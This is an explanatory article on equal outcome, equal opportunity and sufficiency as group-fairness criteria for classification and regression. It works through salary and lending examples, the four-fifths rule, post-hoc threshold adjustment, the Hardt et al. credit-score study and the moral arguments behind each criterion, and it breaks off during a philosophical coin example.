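# Equal outcome and equal opportunity as principles of group fairness, and what happens to them in regression

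## Predictions, groups and the two principles

Group fairness requires a predictive model to treat groups of people, such as men and women, alike. Two principles define what this means. *Equal outcome* requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. *Equal opportunity* requires this only among people with the same recorded result, such as borrowers who repaid their loans. Computer scientists developed both principles mainly for yes-or-no decisions such as lending and hiring. Many models instead predict a number, such as a salary or an insurance premium. For these models, the principles need to be restated and sometimes stop working.

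Suppose a model predicts salaries for people in two groups. One fairness condition is that both groups get the same distribution of predictions. Another is that people who earn the same get the same predictions, whichever group they are in. A model can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, if one group earns more, a model that predicted every salary exactly would give equal earners the same prediction but give the two groups different distributions.

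US labour statistics show a median pay gap within occupations of about $7,000 in men's favour. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), four language models invented workers for the same occupations, and the median gap in the invented salaries was zero. If those salaries are read as predictions, the typical prediction within an occupation is much the same for men and women. The data can't show whether men and women who earn the same get the same predictions, because the invented workers have no real salaries to compare with.

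WXYZ's *Interactive* (2026) reports on Harvard and MIT research covering 86,000 AI responses, in which the same job candidate got very different salary advice depending on gender. That research varies only the candidate's gender, whereas equal outcome and equal opportunity compare whole groups of people. Individual fairness, as *Error Parity Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) describes it, differs from both and concerns whether similar individuals receive similar treatment.

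### What the model predicts

*A* stands for the group, *X* for the other information the model receives, *Y* for the recorded value the model tries to predict, and *Ŷ* (read "Y-hat") for its prediction of *Y*. Both principles use only recorded data, and a recorded value may differ from the true value it is meant to measure. For example, a payroll file can contain mistakes, and a supervisor's rating can reflect the supervisor's prejudice as well as the work.

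In *classification*, *Y* is one of a few classes, often just yes or no, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. In *regression*, *Y* is a number. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) gives the examples of how much to lend for a home loan and how much to charge for insurance.

Credit scoring falls between classification and regression. A FICO score, the best-known American credit score, is a number, like the output of a regression, and a lender turns it into a decision by accepting everyone above some threshold. But the outcome the score predicts, whether the person repays, has only two values, so the recorded labels divide people into two large classes.

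### Independence and conditional independence

Two quantities are *independent* when knowing one gives no information about the other. If predictions are independent of group, seeing only a person's predicted salary doesn't help anyone guess that person's group.

*Conditional independence* makes the same demand within slices of the population. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and reading ability go together, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Among children of exactly the same age the link should more or less vanish, which makes the two quantities independent conditional on age. The symbol for independence is ⊥, and a vertical bar means "given", so equal outcome and equal opportunity become:

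- **Equal outcome (independence):** Ŷ ⊥ A. For any two groups *a* and *b* and any number *t*, P(Ŷ ≤ t | A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ t | A = b).
- **Equal opportunity (separation):** Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. For any two groups, any *t* and any recorded value *y*, P(Ŷ ≤ t | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ t | Y = y, A = b).

The equations must hold for every *t*, so they constrain the whole distribution, including its spread and its tails. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, point out that one can weaken either condition by requiring only equal averages, or equal averages and variances.

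If a lender's score satisfies one of these conditions, any yes-or-no decision that applies a single threshold on the score to everybody satisfies it too. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) warn in the textbook chapter *Classification* that using separate thresholds for separate groups can break independence.

Neither condition restricts what goes into the model. An auditor needs only three columns of data: group, recorded value and prediction. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such tests "oblivious". They are useful when a company keeps its model secret, but two models that reach their predictions in very different ways can get the same result.

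A third criterion, *sufficiency*, swaps the roles of prediction and recorded value: Y ⊥ A | Ŷ. Among people who get the same prediction, recorded values have the same distribution in every group, so a predicted salary of $45,000 means the same thing for a woman as for a man. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is nearly the same as calibration by group, under which 70 per cent of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 turn out to be positive cases. Barocas and colleagues observe that ordinary training often produces sufficiency, at least approximately, if group membership can be predicted from the model's inputs, so they doubt that imposing it would change much in practice.

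### One name for two conditions

The phrase "equal opportunity" has two meanings in this literature, and the difference is large enough to cause real mistakes.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris use "equal opportunity" for the full condition Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, which they present as one of the two principles behind group fairness, alongside equal outcome. Hardt and colleagues, who made the phrase popular in machine learning, call the full condition "equalized odds". They keep "equal opportunity" for a weaker condition on yes-or-no predictions, which requires groups to have equal true positive rates. People with the good outcome, such as borrowers who repay, should have the same chance of a favourable prediction whatever their group. This condition does not cover people who default. A bank that lent to 80 per cent of people who would repay in both groups, but to 40 per cent of those who would default in one group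 and 10 per cent in the other, would meet the weaker condition but not the full one.

From here on, "equal opportunity" means the full condition and "true-positive parity" means the weaker one. The full condition suits regression better because the weaker one needs a class of positive cases, and a target such as salary has no such class.

| Name | What it requires | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outcome, independence | Same distribution of predictions in every group | Demographic parity, statistical parity |
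| Equal opportunity, separation | Same distribution of predictions among people with the same recorded value | Equalized odds (in classification) |
| True-positive parity | Same true positive rate in every group | "Equal opportunity" in Hardt and colleagues |
| Sufficiency | Same distribution of recorded values among people with the same prediction | Calibration by group (nearly equivalent, for yes-or-no outcomes) |

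The table could be much longer. Barocas and colleagues end their chapter with a dictionary of nineteen entries, nine of which are separation or a relaxation of it. They list "group fairness" itself as a synonym for independence.

### The salary example

A small numerical example shows what the definitions demand. Amounts are in thousands of dollars a year. There are two groups of equal size. Recorded salaries follow a normal distribution, with mean 40 in group 1 and mean 50 in group 2, and the standard deviation is 10 in both. The model has the person's group as an input, along with one signal:

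X = Y + noise,

where the noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and has nothing to do with either salary or group. One can think of *X* as a rough estimate of pay from somebody's CV.

Labour economists have used the same mathematics since the 1970s. In a model that goes back to Edmund Phelps, an employer cannot observe a worker's skill, so it uses a noisy test score and the worker's group to predict that skill and pays a wage equal to the prediction. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) gives the prediction formula, and *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) surveys later work. Here, salary replaces skill and the signal replaces the test score.

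Suppose the aim is to make the average squared error, E[(Y − Ŷ)²], as small as possible. Among people with the same signal and the same group, the single number that minimises squared error is their average salary. The best predictor is therefore the conditional expectation E[Y | X, A]. With normal distributions this is a straight line in *X* that passes through the group mean, and its slope is the covariance of *X* and *Y* divided by the variance of *X*. The covariance is 100, because the noise is unrelated to salary. The variance of *X* is 100 + 100 = 200. The slope is thus 0.5, and

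Ŷ = group mean + 0.5 × (X − group mean).

A signal of 60 gives a prediction of 50 in group 1 and 55 in group 2. Each prediction is halfway between the signal and the group mean because, on average, half of a signal's deviation from that mean is real and half is noise. The group mean would get more weight if the signal were noisier, and none if the signal were perfect.

The error follows directly. Substituting for *X* gives

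Ŷ − Y = 0.5 × noise − 0.5 × (Y − group mean).

The two parts are independent and each has variance 0.25 × 100 = 25, so the mean squared error is 50. Predicting the group mean for everybody would give 100.

The best predictor fails equal outcome because its average predictions for the two groups are 40 and 50. Average salaries also differ by 10, but predictions vary less around their group averages, with a standard deviation of about 7.1 compared with 10 for salaries. Relative to this spread, the gap between the groups is larger in the predictions than in the salaries.

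Equal opportunity fails as well. People who earn exactly 45 have signals that average 45 in both groups, but their predictions average 42.5 in group 1 and 47.5 in group 2. The same gap of 5 appears at every salary. In the general formula that Aigner and Cain derive, the average prediction at a given true value depends on the group mean as long as the signal is imperfect.

Sufficiency, however, holds exactly. Among people with a prediction of 45, salaries in each group average 45 with a variance of 50. Economists use a similar standard. Fang and Moro note that "economic discrimination" means different pay for workers with the same expected productivity. An employer who pays everyone the best prediction does not discriminate in this sense, even though the prediction formula fails both fairness principles.

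### When recorded values form a continuum

The definitions do not require *Y* to be a class. Hardt and colleagues state that their full condition applies to values in any space, including continuous ones, but they spend most of their paper on the yes-or-no case. Similarly, *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) proves results about the trade-off between separation and utility for continuous, discrete and mixed variables, but its training method is for discrete recorded values and discrete groups. The condition is easy to write down for a continuous outcome such as salary, but difficult to use.

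With yes-or-no predictions, an auditor can check equal outcome by comparing the share of each group that gets a yes. A predicted salary is a number, so the auditor has to compare each group's entire distribution of predictions instead. A common shortcut is *mean parity*, which compares only the groups' average predictions. *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a regression on wage data. Two groups can satisfy mean parity even if one of them gets all the very high and very low predictions.

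Regression also has no "qualified" class whose members could claim equal treatment. One could create such a class by setting a salary threshold of 45 and counting everyone above it as a high earner. The result would then depend on the threshold, and the test would treat a person earning 46 the same as a person earning 90.

The main difficulty is that almost no two people have exactly the same value. If each group in the salary example has 10,000 members and the file records pay to the dollar, the expected number of people earning exactly $45,000 is about 0.35 in each group. Xi and Yu note that in training data generally, a value may not occur even twice, and that researchers have not agreed on how to formulate fairness for regression. An auditor can pool people with similar salaries, but the groups' averages can still differ within a band. Between $40,000 and $50,000, members of group 1 earn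 $44,600 on average and members of group 2 earn $45,400, so even a model that predicted every salary perfectly would show a gap between them.

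## The two principles for yes-or-no decisions

When both the recorded label *Y* and the prediction *Ŷ* can only be 0 or 1, a single number describes the predictions in a group: the share of people who get a 1. Take a lender that accepts applicants (Ŷ = 1) or rejects them (Ŷ = 0), and let Y = 1 mark the qualified applicants, who repay. For two groups, independence is one equality of acceptance rates:

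P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2).

Separation requires equal acceptance rates among qualified applicants and, separately, among unqualified ones:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2),

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 2).

The *true positive rate* is the share of qualified people whom the lender accepts, and the *false positive rate* is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. True-positive parity keeps only the equation for qualified people. Rejection rates need no separate equations because they are 1 minus the acceptance rates.

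"Positive" here means favourable. Studies of loan default often treat default as the positive class instead, and *Classification* warns that this reverses the meanings of false positive and false negative.

### An example with 200 applicants

Two groups have 100 applicants each. In group 1, 30 are qualified, and in group 2, 60 are. The following confusion table counts decisions by recorded label for a classifier that satisfies independence.

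| Applicants | Accepted | Rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, qualified (30) | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Group 1, unqualified (70) | 14 | 56 | 20% |
| **Group 1, all (100)** | **38** | **62** | **38%** |
| Group 2, qualified (60) | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| Group 2, unqualified (40) | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| **Group 2, all (100)** | **38** | **62** | **38%** |

The lender accepts 38 people from each group but violates both equations for separation. A qualified applicant has an 80 per cent chance of being accepted in group 1 and a 60 per cent chance in group 2. Unqualified applicants are also more likely to be accepted in group 1. Some difference of this kind is unavoidable at this acceptance rate because group 1 has only 30 qualified members, so at least 8 of the 38 people accepted from it must be unqualified.

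A second classifier treats group 1 exactly as before but accepts more people from group 2, and it satisfies separation.

| Applicants | Accepted | Rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, qualified (30) | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Group 1, unqualified (70) | 14 | 56 | 20% |
| **Group 1, all (100)** | **38** | **62** | **38%** |
| Group 2, qualified (60) | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Group 2, unqualified (40) | 8 | 32 | 20% |
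| **Group 2, all (100)** | **56** | **44** | **56%** |

Now the acceptance rates are 38 and 56 per cent, so independence fails. The gap of 18 percentage points arises because group 2 has 30 more qualified people, each with an 80 per cent chance of acceptance, compared with 20 per cent for an unqualified person. The gap would disappear only if qualified and unqualified people had the same chance, which would make the decisions useless to the lender. A classifier that made no mistakes would also satisfy separation, and it would accept 30 people from group 1 and 60 from group 2.

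True-positive parity is much less restrictive. Suppose the lender accepts 24 qualified and 28 unqualified people from group 1, and 48 qualified and 4 unqualified people from group 2. The true positive rate is 80 per cent in both groups, and the lender accepts 52 people from each. But the false positive rate is 40 per cent in group 1 and 10 per cent in group 2.

### The four-fifths rule

Acceptance rates almost never match exactly, so a practical test of independence needs some slack. An auditor can limit either the difference between the rates or their ratio. The best-known ratio test is the American four-fifths rule. It belongs to guidelines on hiring tests and other selection procedures that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, adopted jointly with other federal agencies in 1978. Under the EEOC (2024) text of these guidelines, enforcement agencies generally see evidence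 of "adverse impact" when the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. To pass, a selection procedure must satisfy

lowest acceptance rate / highest acceptance rate ≥ 0.8.

Of the two classifiers above, the one that satisfies independence has a ratio of 1. The one that satisfies separation has a ratio of 38/56, or about 0.68, and would have to accept 45 people from group 1 to pass. A classifier that made no mistakes would have an even lower ratio of 0.5.

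Comparing acceptance rates by ratio and by difference can lead to opposite conclusions. Rates of 5 and 10 per cent fail the four-fifths rule although they are only 5 points apart, while rates of 75 and 90 per cent pass with a gap of 15 points. The rule also compares acceptances rather than rejections, so rates of 90 and 98 per cent pass easily even though rejection is five times as common in the first group.

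The guidelines allow exceptions to the 80 per cent line. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. For example, if an employer picks five of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is exactly 0.8, but picking one fewer woman would lower it to 0.6.

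Failing the test also does not settle whether an employer has discriminated. The employer can defend a selection procedure by validating it, for example with data showing that its scores predict job performance. This defence uses the kind of information about *Y* that independence leaves out.

The rule may soon disappear from federal guidance. A Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers towards race-based decisions. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson dispute this, arguing in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) that the opinion misdescribes how the legal standard of proof works.

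The EEOC has since announced plans to rescind the guidelines. The proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Seyfarth's briefing *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact would survive because Congress wrote it into the statute.

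### Adjusting thresholds by group

A lender that already has a score can often satisfy either principle without building or retraining a model. The method of Hardt and colleagues changes only the step that turns the score into a decision. It requires data on scores, groups and recorded labels, but no access to the model's inputs.

With a high threshold, the lender accepts few people, whether qualified or not. As it lowers the threshold, the true positive rate and the false positive rate both rise. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). The curve starts where the lender accepts nobody and ends where it accepts everybody. Each group has its own curve, and a higher curve means the score better separates that group's qualified members from its unqualified ones.

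True-positive parity is fairly easy to reach. The lender chooses a target, such as accepting 80 per cent of qualified people, and finds the threshold in each group that meets it. If the curves have no jumps, such a threshold always exists. The lender can then search over targets for the most profitable one.

Separation also requires equal false positive rates, so all groups must end up at the same point on the plot. Their curves might meet only at the two ends, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody. In that case no set of fixed thresholds gives a useful solution, and the lender has to make some decisions at random.

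The 200 applicants can illustrate this. Suppose the score is less accurate for group 1, and the best it can do there with a false positive rate of 20 per cent is to accept 80 per cent of the qualified people. In group 2, a threshold with the same false positive rate accepts 51 of the 60 qualified people, or 85 per cent. Two other thresholds are available in group 2:

- A strict threshold accepts 42 qualified and 4 unqualified people.
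- A lenient threshold accepts 54 qualified and 12 unqualified people.

The lender accepts everyone above the strict threshold, rejects everyone below the lenient one and tosses a coin for each of the 20 people in between. Twelve of those 20 are qualified, so on average the coin tosses add 6 qualified and 4 unqualified people. This brings the totals to 48 qualified and 8 unqualified people, as in the second table. Compared with the single threshold that accepts 51 qualified people, the lender turns away three more qualified people without avoiding any bad loans.

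By mixing thresholds in this way, the lender can reach any pair of rates between a group's curve and the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. Under separation, it can only use pairs it can reach for every group. At each false positive rate, the lowest curve therefore determines the highest true positive rate the lender can use for all groups.

The same idea works if the lender has only a model's yes-or-no decisions and no score, because it can reverse some of those decisions at random. For each group, the lender chooses the probability of final acceptance after an initial yes and after an initial no, which makes four probabilities for two groups. Expected loss and the fairness conditions are linear in these probabilities, so a linear program can find the values that minimize expected loss while meeting the conditions.

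### Why adjusting the best score is optimal

Hardt and colleagues prove that a model that takes fairness into account during training cannot do better than one corrected afterwards, provided that the corrected model's score is the best predictor, E[Y | X, A]. For a yes-or-no label, this score is the probability that a person with given features and group membership is qualified.

The proof starts with any classifier that satisfies the chosen fairness condition. The classifier then judges each applicant using the features of a random person with the same score and group, instead of the applicant's own. People who share a score and a group all have the same probability of being qualified, so their features carry no further information about who is qualified. The swap therefore leaves the expected loss and every true and false positive rate unchanged. The new decisions depend only on score,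 group and chance, so some rule of that kind is at least as good as any other fair classifier.

Real scores only approximate the best one, and Hardt and colleagues also bound the harm this does. For each combination of group and label, the share of people above a given threshold may differ between the actual score and the best score. If *d* is the largest such difference for any threshold, some adjusted version of the actual score has an expected loss at most 2√2 × *d* above the optimum. When no mistake has a loss greater than 1 and *d* is 0.01, the excess is less than 0.03.

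When the score is poor, the guarantee means little, and it may be better to impose the condition during training. *Classification* notes that training-time methods can achieve the highest utility but require the raw data and control over the training process. It also records the common objection that a lender who adjusts scores afterwards is openly holding different groups to different thresholds. In the United States, a lender that did this by race would have to consider the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibits racial discrimination in credit.

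### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on American credit scores from 2003, using figures that the Federal Reserve published in 2007. They report a sample of 301,536 scores. The table in *Classification* covers 174,047 people with both a score and a recorded outcome: 133,165 white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian. People counted as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months.

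In the study, a hypothetical lender breaks even on people with an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting. This was the rate at a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans. A bad loan therefore costs the lender about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as turning away a good borrower. Under each of five strategies, the lender picks the most profitable thresholds allowed.

| Strategy | Constraint on the lender | Share of maximum profit |
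|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | None; thresholds may differ by group | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| True-positive parity | Same acceptance rate among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Separation | Same acceptance rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Independence | Same acceptance rate overall | 69.8% |

Independence costs the lender about 30 per cent of its profit, more than four times as much as true-positive parity. The cost of separation falls in between. The score predicts default most accurately for white borrowers. True-positive parity lets the lender benefit from that accuracy, whereas separation forces it to classify every group as poorly as the group that is hardest to classify.

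The strategies also distribute mistakes differently. With the maximum-profit or race-blind thresholds, Black people who would not default have a much harder time getting a loan than other non-defaulters. Under independence, the pattern reverses. *Classification* repeats the comparison but leaves out true-positive parity and uses a setting where a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. At maximum profit, the true positive rate for Asian borrowers is twice the rate for Black borrowers. Under independence, the false positive rate for Black borrowers is more than three times the rate for Asian borrowers. Separation removes both gaps because it requires true and false positive rates to be equal across groups.

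The profit figures are best read as an illustration. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account as the outcome, partly because a higher default rate makes the differences between the strategies easier to see. At a score of 620, 18 per cent of people default on at least one account, but the chance of default on a new loan is about 2 per cent. The published data are also aggregates, so nobody could retrain the score under a fairness condition. *Classification* cautions that estimates based on adjusting thresholds alone may overstate the lost profit.

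### What the binary case makes easy

Both principles are easy to check for yes-or-no decisions. With two groups and two labels, eight counts are enough to test either one, one count for each combination of group, label and decision. For the four groups in the credit study, independence requires three equations and separation requires six, whereas for predicted salaries both require infinitely many.

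More data solves most measurement problems when the label is yes or no. A true positive rate of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points when measured on 30 qualified people, and 0.7 points when measured on 3,000. More data helps much less when the label is an exact salary, because few people earn exactly the same amount.

The label also shows who should be accepted. A lender should accept people who will repay, so the acceptance rate among people who repay shows how well the lender treats those who should get a loan. In regression, a label such as a recorded salary doesn't show who should get a favorable decision, and prediction errors vary in size and direction.

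Even the optimality proof depends on *Y* having only two possible values. If two borrowers have the same probability of repaying, their outcomes have the same distribution. But two workers with the same expected salary of $45,000 may have different distributions, for example if one has fixed pay and the other is paid on commission. Their features then contain information about *Y* that the best predictor leaves out, because it gives only the expected salary.

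## What each principle assumes about merit

In the salary example, group 2 earns 10 more than group 1 on average. A model that satisfies equal outcome leaves this gap out of its predictions, while a model that satisfies equal opportunity can reproduce some or all of it. The choice between them depends on whether the gap reflects something that ought to affect how people fare. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) complain that researchers usually defend fairness metrics by their mathematical properties and rarely explain the moral assumptions behind them.

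### The argument for equal outcome

One argument for equal outcome blames the recorded gap on injustice or bad measurement:

1. Individuals differ in ability and ambition, but these differences cancel out across groups.
2. If recorded values still differ between groups, the cause is past injustice or biased measurement.
3. Predictions that affect people's lives should not pass such differences on.

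The idea that differences cancel out comes from *Relative notions of fairness*, the chapter after *Classification* in the same textbook. Nothing guarantees that they do, since groups can differ in age, for example, or in the occupations their members prefer. The chapter therefore applies the idea only to groups that society has long ranked above or below each other, such as races. For these groups, unequal outcomes are a good sign of unequal opportunities earlier on. That makes premise 2 a reasonable presumption, which evidence about a particular case could overturn.

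In regression, premise 1 is also too weak to justify equal outcome. If differences in ability and ambition cancel out on average, the groups should get equal average predictions (mean parity). Equal outcome requires independence, which follows only if the whole distribution of ability and ambition is the same in every group.

Critics of premise 3 point out that it rules out even a perfect model if the groups' recorded values differ. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) summarizes their view: an algorithm's job is to predict the world as it is, not to change it. The usual reply is that the model is perfect only relative to its data. For instance, if police profile one population more heavily, that population's recorded reoffending rate may be misleading.

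This reply deals with biased measurement but not with past injustice, because an unjust gap can still be real. Suppose group 1 earns 10 less because its members went to worse schools. A statistical office that fills in missing salaries should reproduce the gap, but an employer that uses the same model to set pay would prolong it. The perfect-model objection is therefore much stronger for models used to describe people than for models used to decide what they get.

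Even a model that decides what people get can undo only some injustice. *Relative notions of fairness* warns that a bank that ignored every effect of past oppression might lend large sums to people who could not repay. The chapter presents the idea as more attractive in insurance, where many people want insurers to ignore the cost of expensive conditions that customers could not control.

Another argument for equal outcome is that every group has an equal claim to some good, so each should get a proportional share. This argument doesn't depend on recorded values, so data about them can't refute it. However, equal shares of a resource do not always bring equal benefits. For example, targeted advertisements may tell wealthier people about useful products while steering poorer people towards payday loans.

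Equal outcome also allows a decision maker to treat one group carelessly. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that hires the same share of applicants from two groups, but selects diligently in one and carelessly in the other. The company then hires more unqualified people from the second group, they perform worse, and their group acquires a bad track record. This can happen without ill intent, because the company may have more data on the group it has always hired from. A similar real pattern is the "glass cliff", in which struggling firms are more likely to appoint women and people of colour as chief executives, and then tend to replace them with white men when results are poor.

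Equal outcome leaves even more room for carelessness when predictions are numbers. An employer could give group 2 its real salary predictions and give each member of group 1 a number drawn at random from the distribution of those predictions. The two groups' distributions would match exactly, but nothing that people in group 1 had done would affect their pay.

Defenders of equal outcome can answer that it was never meant to be enough by itself. *Relative notions of fairness* treats statistical criteria as one part of fairness, alongside procedural protections. Equal opportunity and sufficiency can also miss unfairness. If a random half of a group's would-be loan applicants did not apply, a lender's figures would look as fair as before under all three criteria, even if the lender had discouraged those people from applying.

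The American legal doctrine of *disparate impact* is related to equal outcome. Under it, a practice can be illegal because of its effects on a group, even if nobody intended them. The four-fifths rule is a rough test for such effects. Workers traditionally had to show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The employer could reply that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, and the workers then had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.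 The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026 (ABC News, 2026, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*), and the Federal Trade Commission pared back the doctrine in August (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). The EEOC has also revoked its guidance on employers' use of criminal records (Law360, *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*). Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the statute itself.

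### The argument for equal opportunity

The argument for equal opportunity starts from trust in the record:

1. The recorded value is a fair measure of what people deserve.
2. People who deserve the same should have the same prospects, whatever their group.
3. Group differences in predictions therefore need no excuse if they follow from recorded values, but any further difference does.

*Classification* describes the recorded label as giving "a sense of merit", because it divides people into classes with an equal claim to acceptance.

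The main objection to premise 1 is that equal opportunity preserves every bias in the recorded data. Suppose an employer has long paid women $10,000 less than men for the same work. A woman who earns $40,000 then does the same work as a man who earns $50,000, but equal opportunity compares her with a man who earns $40,000. A model that predicts $40,000 for her and for the man who earns $40,000 passes the test, and an employer could use it to set next year's pay.

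*Classification* argues that this complaint applies to any model trained on such a record, and that if people cannot agree on an adequate target, it may be right to stop using machine learning for the task. That is sound advice, but the bias still affects the two principles differently. If men and women do equally valuable work and the record understates the value of every woman's work by the same amount, equal outcome removes the bias, while equal opportunity preserves it.

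The problem for premise 2 is that the best predictor generally violates equal opportunity, as in the salary example. When it does, any model that satisfies equal opportunity must be less accurate than it could be for at least one group, and critics ask how that can be fair.

Supporters reply that unequal errors show who is harmed by mistakes. If the best predictor set pay in the salary example, people who earn 45 would lose 2.5 on average in group 1 and gain 2.5 in group 2, only because the signal is noisy and the model gives weight to the group mean. Checking each group's average error would not reveal this, since both averages are zero. Publishing error rates by group can also encourage decision makers to collect better data.

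*Relative notions of fairness* concedes that equal error rates are harder to connect to a moral idea than the other main criteria. It proposes connecting them to the idea that decision makers should avoid adding to existing disadvantage. On this view, jailing a defendant who would not have reoffended is a more serious wrong than releasing one who does, and it also harms the defendant's family. If a model sets salaries, the equivalent mistake is to predict too low a salary.

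McNamara proves that when yes-or-no decisions satisfy equal opportunity, the gap in acceptance rates between groups equals the gap in their shares of qualified people times the difference between the true and false positive rates. The 18-point gap among the 200 applicants in the previous section is an example. A useful classifier that satisfies equal opportunity therefore shrinks the difference between the groups, unless its decisions are perfect. Someone who thinks the record measures desert exactly must then accept decisions that understate how much the groups differ in desert.

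### Circumstance, desert and utility

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, Heidari, Loi and colleagues compare fairness criteria using theories of equality of opportunity from philosophy and economics. These theories separate *circumstance*, such as race or family background, from *effort*, a label for everything that can justify inequality. *Utility* measures how well a person does. In a version based on the philosopher John Rawls, people with equal effort should face the same distribution of utility, whatever their circumstances.

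For a predictive model, group takes the place of circumstance. Let *D* be the utility a person deserves and *B* the utility the person actually gets. The model then gives the person an advantage, or a disadvantage if the result is negative, of

U = B − D.

Among people with the same *D*, fairness requires *U* to have the same distribution in every group. Different choices of *D* and *B* give different criteria.

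| Criterion | What a person deserves (*D*) | What a person gets (*B*) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outcome | The same for everybody | The prediction |
| Equal opportunity | The recorded value | The prediction |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everybody | The squared error |
| Sufficiency | The prediction | The recorded value |

For equal opportunity, *U* is *Ŷ* − *Y*. Among people with the same recorded value *Y*, subtracting *Y* shifts every prediction by the same amount, so *U* has the same distribution in every group exactly when *Ŷ* does. Heidari and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no labels, and the same reasoning applies to salaries.

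Sufficiency needs a different theory, *luck egalitarianism*, because *D* now depends on the model. The economist John Roemer argues that circumstances affect effort too, so a person's effort should be measured by their rank within their own group. Suppose that years of education count as effort, and that Alice and Bob both have 5 years, Anna has 3 and Ben has 7. Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects under the Rawlsian version, but under Roemer's, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, since each has the most education among applicants of their sex.

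Roemer's idea implies equal outcome when applied to recorded salaries. Someone who earns 45 in group 1 has the same rank as someone who earns 55 in group 2, because each earns more than about 69 per cent of their own group. If people of equal rank face the same distribution of predictions, so do the two groups, because each has the same share of members at every rank. One can therefore believe that salaries reflect merit within each group and still favour equal outcome between groups.

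Heidari and colleagues also tested what happens when someone uses a fairness measure whose moral assumptions do not hold. They trained linear regressions on data from 1,994 American communities to predict violent crime per head, and reversed the scale so that higher values meant less crime. They then invented formulas for the utility that communities get from their recorded and predicted values, one for majority-white communities and another for the rest.

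One method maximised the average utility of the worse-off group, subject to a limit on squared error. A second method, included for comparison, was known to reduce group differences in overprediction and underprediction. It quickly brought those differences to zero, but the worse-off group had very low utility. With the first method, loosening the limit on error raised both utility and the group differences in errors.

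The invented formulas explain much of this result. Utility in majority-white communities is 1 − 0.5 × Ŷ × (1 − Y). With values between 0 and 1, it never exceeds 1, and higher predictions can only reduce it. In other communities, utility is 1 + 2Ŷ + 3ŶY − Y, which is at least 1 when predictions are accurate. Majority-white communities are therefore the worse-off group when predictions are reasonably accurate. The comparison method works by raising the average prediction, which tends to hurt that group. The experiment shows that equal errors can coexist with low welfare, but not how often this happens in practice.

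Heidari and colleagues let experts and the people affected decide what counts as effort. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, prefer the word "desert", because some things that justify inequality have nothing to do with effort. They asked online participants 55 questions each about hypothetical defendants, including which of two deserved more leniency. Participants wanted to consider race, gender, age and criminal history as well as the recorded and predicted labels. The study was small, but it is some evidence that people do not equate desert with a recorded label. The researchers do not recommend settling moral questions by crowdsourcing.

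### Does fairness require either principle?

Some philosophers doubt that a fair model has to satisfy either principle. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines that each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. No other algorithm can be expected to do better, and this one does not use the room assignments.

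Room A has 12 people with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 with a 0.125 chance. Room B has 10 people with a 0.6 chance and 10 with a 0.4 chance. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, all people | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads, coin lands heads | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Predicted heads, coin lands tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

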